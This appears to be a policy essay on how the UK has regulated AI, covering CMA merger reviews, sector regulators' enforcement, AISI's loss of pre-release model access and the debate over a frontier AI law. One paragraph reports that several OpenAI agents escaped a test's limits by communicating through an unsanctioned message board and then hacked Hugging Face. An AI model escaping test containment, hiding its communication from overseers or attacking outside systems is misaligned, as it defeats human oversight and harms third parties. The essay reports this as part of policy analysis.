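The CMA was more worried in its April 2024 update. It had found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Some of these firms supplied the chips or cloud computing that AI developers needed. Several also controlled the phones, search engines and office software through which people would use AI. The CMA feared that they could restrict rivals' access to essential inputs, steer customers towards their own models, and use partnerships to strengthen their market power. Few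 regulators had described these risks so early or in such detail.

Acting on them was harder. Bird & Bird count five merger investigations into AI deals since December 2023:

| Deal | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | No jurisdiction, because Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, because Alphabet had not gained material influence |
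| Amazon and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, because the deal did not meet the tests for turnover or market share |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No jurisdiction, because Microsoft's influence had not become control |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | Jurisdiction, because Microsoft took on staff and know-how, but no likely harm to competition |

The CMA took 15 months to reach its decision on OpenAI, and it did not block or change any of the five deals. Some of the deals may have been harmless. In the Mistral and Alphabet cases, for example, the AI companies remained free to buy cloud computing elsewhere. The Amazon decision showed a gap in the law, because the CMA could not examine the deal fully even if it was harmful.

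Parliament has since narrowed that gap. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can review a deal if one party has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has a link to the UK. Bird & Bird think this test might have allowed the CMA to review Amazon's investment. The Act also lets the CMA set rules of conduct for firms with "strategic market status", meaning lasting power in a digital market. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google that status in general search. The decision covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their work out of those summaries.

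The CMA, an existing regulator, noticed a problem with a new technology and later used new powers against part of it, much as ministers had hoped. But those powers came from years of separate work on digital markets. Ministers introduced the bill that created them less than a month after the white paper, before any monitoring of AI regulation could have informed it. The CMA also has a data and technology unit of 80 people, which a body like the EHRC could not afford.

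### Capacity and willingness

The ICO also used its existing powers to audit companies that make AI recruitment tools, with their agreement. It found that some tools let employers filter out candidates by protected characteristics such as ethnicity. Others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. The companies accepted all of the ICO's recommendations, of which there were about 300. But a company with something to hide can decline a voluntary audit, and no one was compensated as a result of the audits.

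Enforcement has been slower. The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, in 2022, and the case was still in court at the end of 2025. Ofcom has used its online safety powers more quickly. In November 2025 it fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site for failing to check users' ages, and it later opened an investigation into the use of the Grok chatbot on X. Those powers came from a recent statute that set clear duties for companies, which the five principles did not.

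The FCA had taken no enforcement action over AI by early 2026, according to Bird & Bird. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it would not "come after you every time something goes wrong" and would concentrate on egregious failures that firms did not deal with. The FCA preferred to let firms test AI models under its supervision. The lack of fines does not prove that it missed anything, but the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted regulators to run stress tests specific to AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* records that it took 84 written submissions before reporting in January 2026. HFW's *AI in financial services* noted that the committee's criticism partly conflicted with OECD advice,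 which favoured flexible rules based on outcomes. The FCA's caution seems to be a choice about how to regulate, so more money alone would not change it.

The large regulators have continued to build their skills. Their cooperation forum, the DRCF, reports that all four of its members had given staff AI tools by mid-2026. Guidance has taken longer. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) was still developing its code of practice on AI and planning guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

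### What became of the duty and the central functions

Neither the Conservative government nor its Labour successors introduced the duty to have due regard to the principles, which have since become less prominent in ministers' instructions. In January 2026, the technology and business secretaries asked regulators for clear guidance, a plan by May and annual reports on how each had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI" (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). They said that adoption depended on public confidence in safety, but they did not mention the five principles or offer any money.

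The UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) names the 19 regulators that received the letter. Ministers chose sectors where they thought AI had the most potential, and left out the EHRC and Ofcom, which were both on the 2024 list. Several regulators produced plans, including the rail and road regulator (ORR, 2026). The annual reports may show where rules obstruct useful products, but ministers did not ask regulators to count complaints or harms.

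The government delivered some of the central functions. It issued initial guidance on the principles in February 2024 and set up a Central AI Risk Function in DSIT, which SCL describes as helping departments reduce AI risks. It also funded a pilot service in which the four forum members gave innovators free joint advice. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI and Digital Hub pilot report* (2025), the forum thought the service had offered significant value, although it was judging its own project.

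Monitoring made much less progress. On 6 February 2024, ministers told the Commons that they would set up a steering committee of officials and regulators "in the coming months" (statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2024). They also promised targeted consultations on the risk register and on how to monitor and evaluate the framework. The steering committee was still a proposal that May. Regulators can now rate their own skills with *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*, but these self-ratings do not measure whether the whole scheme protects people.

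The government does not appear to have published the risk register or the evaluation it had promised. Ministers had said they would drop the duty only if the scheme worked without it, but they let the duty lapse without publishing any evidence that it did.

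## Could the approach deal with general-purpose AI, and why has no frontier law followed?

The UK government set out in 2023 to regulate AI by its use, but a foundation model has no single use. Ministers acknowledged in the white paper that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were unlikely to be directly "caught" by any single regulator's remit. They still called specific regulatory action on foundation models "premature".

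Suppose one American developer's model runs inside a bank's chatbot, a hospital's note-taking tool and a recruiter's shortlisting software. The FCA can question the bank, the medicines regulator can examine the hospital's tool if it counts as a medical device, and the ICO and the EHRC can investigate the recruiter. A fault in the model would affect all three customers. Each regulator can press the organisation it oversees to stop using the model, but none has a general power to make the developer correct the fault. The ICO and the CMA can pursue developers directly, but only over matters such as personal data and competition.

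Other dangers appear before a model has any customers. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, describes one such incident. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No bank, hospital or recruiter was using those agents, so sector regulators had nothing to assess.

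Ministers justified leaving developers alone by arguing that innovation would suffer if the makers of foundation models had to answer for everything other businesses did with them (paragraph 81). That is a fair objection to broad liability, since a developer cannot foresee every use. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report a model's escape from a test, because those duties concern the developer's own conduct.

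### From "premature" to "eventually"

The government's emphasis changed within months. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could cause catastrophic harm. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

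AISI gave the government technical staff who could examine models themselves, which the white paper had not provided. But it was a unit within DSIT, with no power to demand access to a model or stop its release. Some developers did not keep to the agreement. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 the institute had been unable to get access to some models for testing before release, and that the Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

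In February 2024 the government published its response to the white paper consultation. It now accepted that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly into any regulator's remit, and argued that the few companies developing the most capable ones would eventually need binding duties. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the conditions under which ministers would legislate:

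- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and officials had found a targeted way to reduce the risks.
- Ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not reduce the risks effectively.

These conditions were more useful than the white paper's general promise to act if necessary, because outsiders could check them against events. Ministers did not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met, or when.

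### Which risks should a law cover?

Several organisations had already asked for more. In its July 2023 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that developers report to government on their foundation models if they operated in the UK or sold to British organisations. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, focused on the state's own expertise and proposed a national laboratory to study and test frontier models. AISI came to resemble that laboratory. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, argued that the UK needed a system for reporting AI incidents, like the one aviation has for near misses. Without one, officials would learn about a failure only if a company or a journalist disclosed it.

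The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It wanted more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, and feared that Britain would otherwise depend on overseas companies for a critical technology. The committee considered the debate too focused on catastrophe but still supported mandatory safety tests for powerful models, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the committee also asked for some regulators to have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, a legal review of liability, and common auditing methods.

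The committee also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulators. The risk was obvious because governments needed the AI companies' expertise and access to their models. In her September 2026 letter, Onwurah said that Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, had a clear conflict of interest. He was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Such a conflict makes ministers' reliance on voluntary cooperation harder to defend, even though it does not prove that a company shaped policy.

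Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as a private member's bill in November 2023. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps between them, put principles into law, and required businesses to appoint AI officers. The Lords passed it, but it fell when the 2024 election was called, and he introduced it again in 2025. The bill would have provided much of the strong central coordination that industry had asked for in 2022. It would have done less about frontier models, because the Authority's main job was to oversee other regulators.

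### Labour's promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its planned laws, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law in 2025 would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent body.

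That date passed, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back to stay close to the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they now planned a broader bill, including copyright, for the next parliamentary session. The King's Speech opening that session in 2026 again contained no AI regulation bill. In a Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Labour peer Lord Watson asked why his own government had dropped its commitment in favour of rules at the point of use.

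Peers in that debate disagreed about the remedy. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator but supported a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt the principles, much like the duty his party had shelved. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make AISI a statutory body because a future government could close it overnight. Lord Young shared ministers' 2023 concern about the burden on small firms. He thought developers already had a commercial reason to be safe and pointed out that Anthropic had given its Mythos model to AISI for testing, although the company withheld the next version three months after the debate.

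The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason in the autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law, since training on unlicensed work usually exposes a developer to a civil claim. In any case, a ban on training models in Britain would not protect people there from models trained in California. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the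 training had taken place in the UK.

### AISI loses a model

The voluntary system had its hardest test in September 2026. That spring, according to Tarassenko, AISI had been the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). By 25 September, Kelly had reported a second such case within a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

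Much of the pressure came from Washington. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said this was "because they're American companies".

Narayan (2026) told the Commons on 12 October, in his statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that talks with the developers and the US government had preserved AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported White House request. He also said that government "cannot rely solely" on AI companies to assess and manage the risks.

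### The October measures and the cyber clause

Narayan also announced an extension of a programme that uses frontier AI to strengthen government computer systems. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm and explore ways to verify companies' claims about their systems. An AI taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, whose 2023 review ministers had cited in the white paper, would lead the wider work. None of these measures required anything of developers, though Narayan promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that "we will legislate wherever necessary". In September, peers had already called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026).

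The government did seek one new power, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment, tabled on 19 October, to help officials understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent similar ones. Industry consultation and secondary legislation would follow.

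Smith (2026), who opposed the amendment, described a much wider power in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that the new clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company could come within the bill as a critical supplier. Smith objected that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament almost no time to examine it.

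Both descriptions could be accurate, because ministers can take a broad power and use it narrowly. Leaving the detail to secondary legislation would let them respond quickly to new risks, but Parliament can usually only accept or reject such legislation, not amend it. The bill was close to completion in early December. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and peers were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December.

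### Ten gaps and a refusal

The Commons business committee began its own inquiry on 13 October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of four developers, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

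Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law and policy. Five concern the period before a model is released. The UK has no agreed definition of acceptable risk, no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, too little control over how developers test and use models internally, and no requirement for evidence of safety. The other five are no compulsory incident reporting, no power to halt a model's deployment, weak safeguards for models that anyone can download and that cannot then be withdrawn, inadequate liability and redress, and poor protection for whistleblowers.

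The committee praised AISI but stressed that it was "not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models or disclosure of incidents. It recommended combining targeted laws with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also conceded that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction make most of the leading models, a point ministers would soon rely on.

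Ministers chose to start with the international part. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that common principles should come before a national AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, covering human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses of AI. He set no timetable for a British bill. The same article reports that the government had replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators. The campaigners who complained that this reply was overdue may have written their letter before that date.

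On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his fear that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", and his view that no single country could pass such a law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) and *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) give similar accounts. He still defended oversight by sector (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). If Smith read the cyber clause correctly, Reynolds's position is difficult to reconcile with it, unless ministers mean to hold that power in reserve and use it only for suppliers to essential services.

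### Would a law cost Britain access?

Britain has no leading general-purpose developer, so losing access to foreign models would matter. Frontier models now find software flaws faster than people can, and a hospital or bank that gets a model late may face attackers who already have it. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU places legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models and the UK does not, so the difference of four percentage points is a rough estimate of how many more releases a stricter regime might delay or prevent. It is probably too high for a narrow testing law, because other European rules also cause delays. The 7% figure also shows that companies held some models back from Britain without any frontier law.

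According to Constantin, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, answered Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely do this with imported medicines and cars. Lord Black gave a recent example from technology in the June debate. After the CMA imposed binding rules on Google's search business, Google said it would give publishers more control over their work worldwide. Black chairs a news publishers' association, so he has an interest in such rules. Google also had an established British business to protect, whereas a developer could delay a new model's British launch by a few months and lose much less.

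AISI's record supports parts of both arguments. Without a statute, it gained early access that almost no other government had, and its tests produced useful warnings, such as the finding that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. Constantin notes that officials fear a new regulator could jeopardise this access. But the access was already insecure, and Britain lost some of it in September because of a decision in Washington. A British law could not have overruled the White House. It could have barred Anthropic from selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain until AISI had tested it, but Anthropic was initially offering the model only to American organisations, so the threat would have had little effect. A testing law would therefore work best for models that companies want to sell widely in Britain, and least well for those they offer only in their home countries or use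 internally.

Internal use is becoming more important because developers now use AI to build its successors. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the recent past, probably mostly because of AI. Byrne's committee asked for the full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the redacted passages could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to verify. In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked to see the report in confidence and said the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety. White also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive had just proposed principles for AI safety legislation. At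 least one leading developer therefore accepts the idea of a law, although it might not accept a separate British one.

The G20 plan would avoid that problem if it worked, because the group includes both the United States and China. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and even a successful summit would come more than four years after the white paper. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before then. The business committee also wants an international convention, so its disagreement with ministers is mostly about what Britain should do in the meantime.

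The conditions for legislating published in February 2024 bound only the Conservative government, but much of what they required had happened by December 2026. Voluntary testing had failed at least once, and Burnham had acknowledged that even the cyber bill did not fully address the wider problems of AI. Ministers still doubted that a British law would reduce the risks at an acceptable cost. That doubt is a stronger argument against an approval scheme that delays every release than against compulsory incident reporting, which developers could comply with after launching a model.
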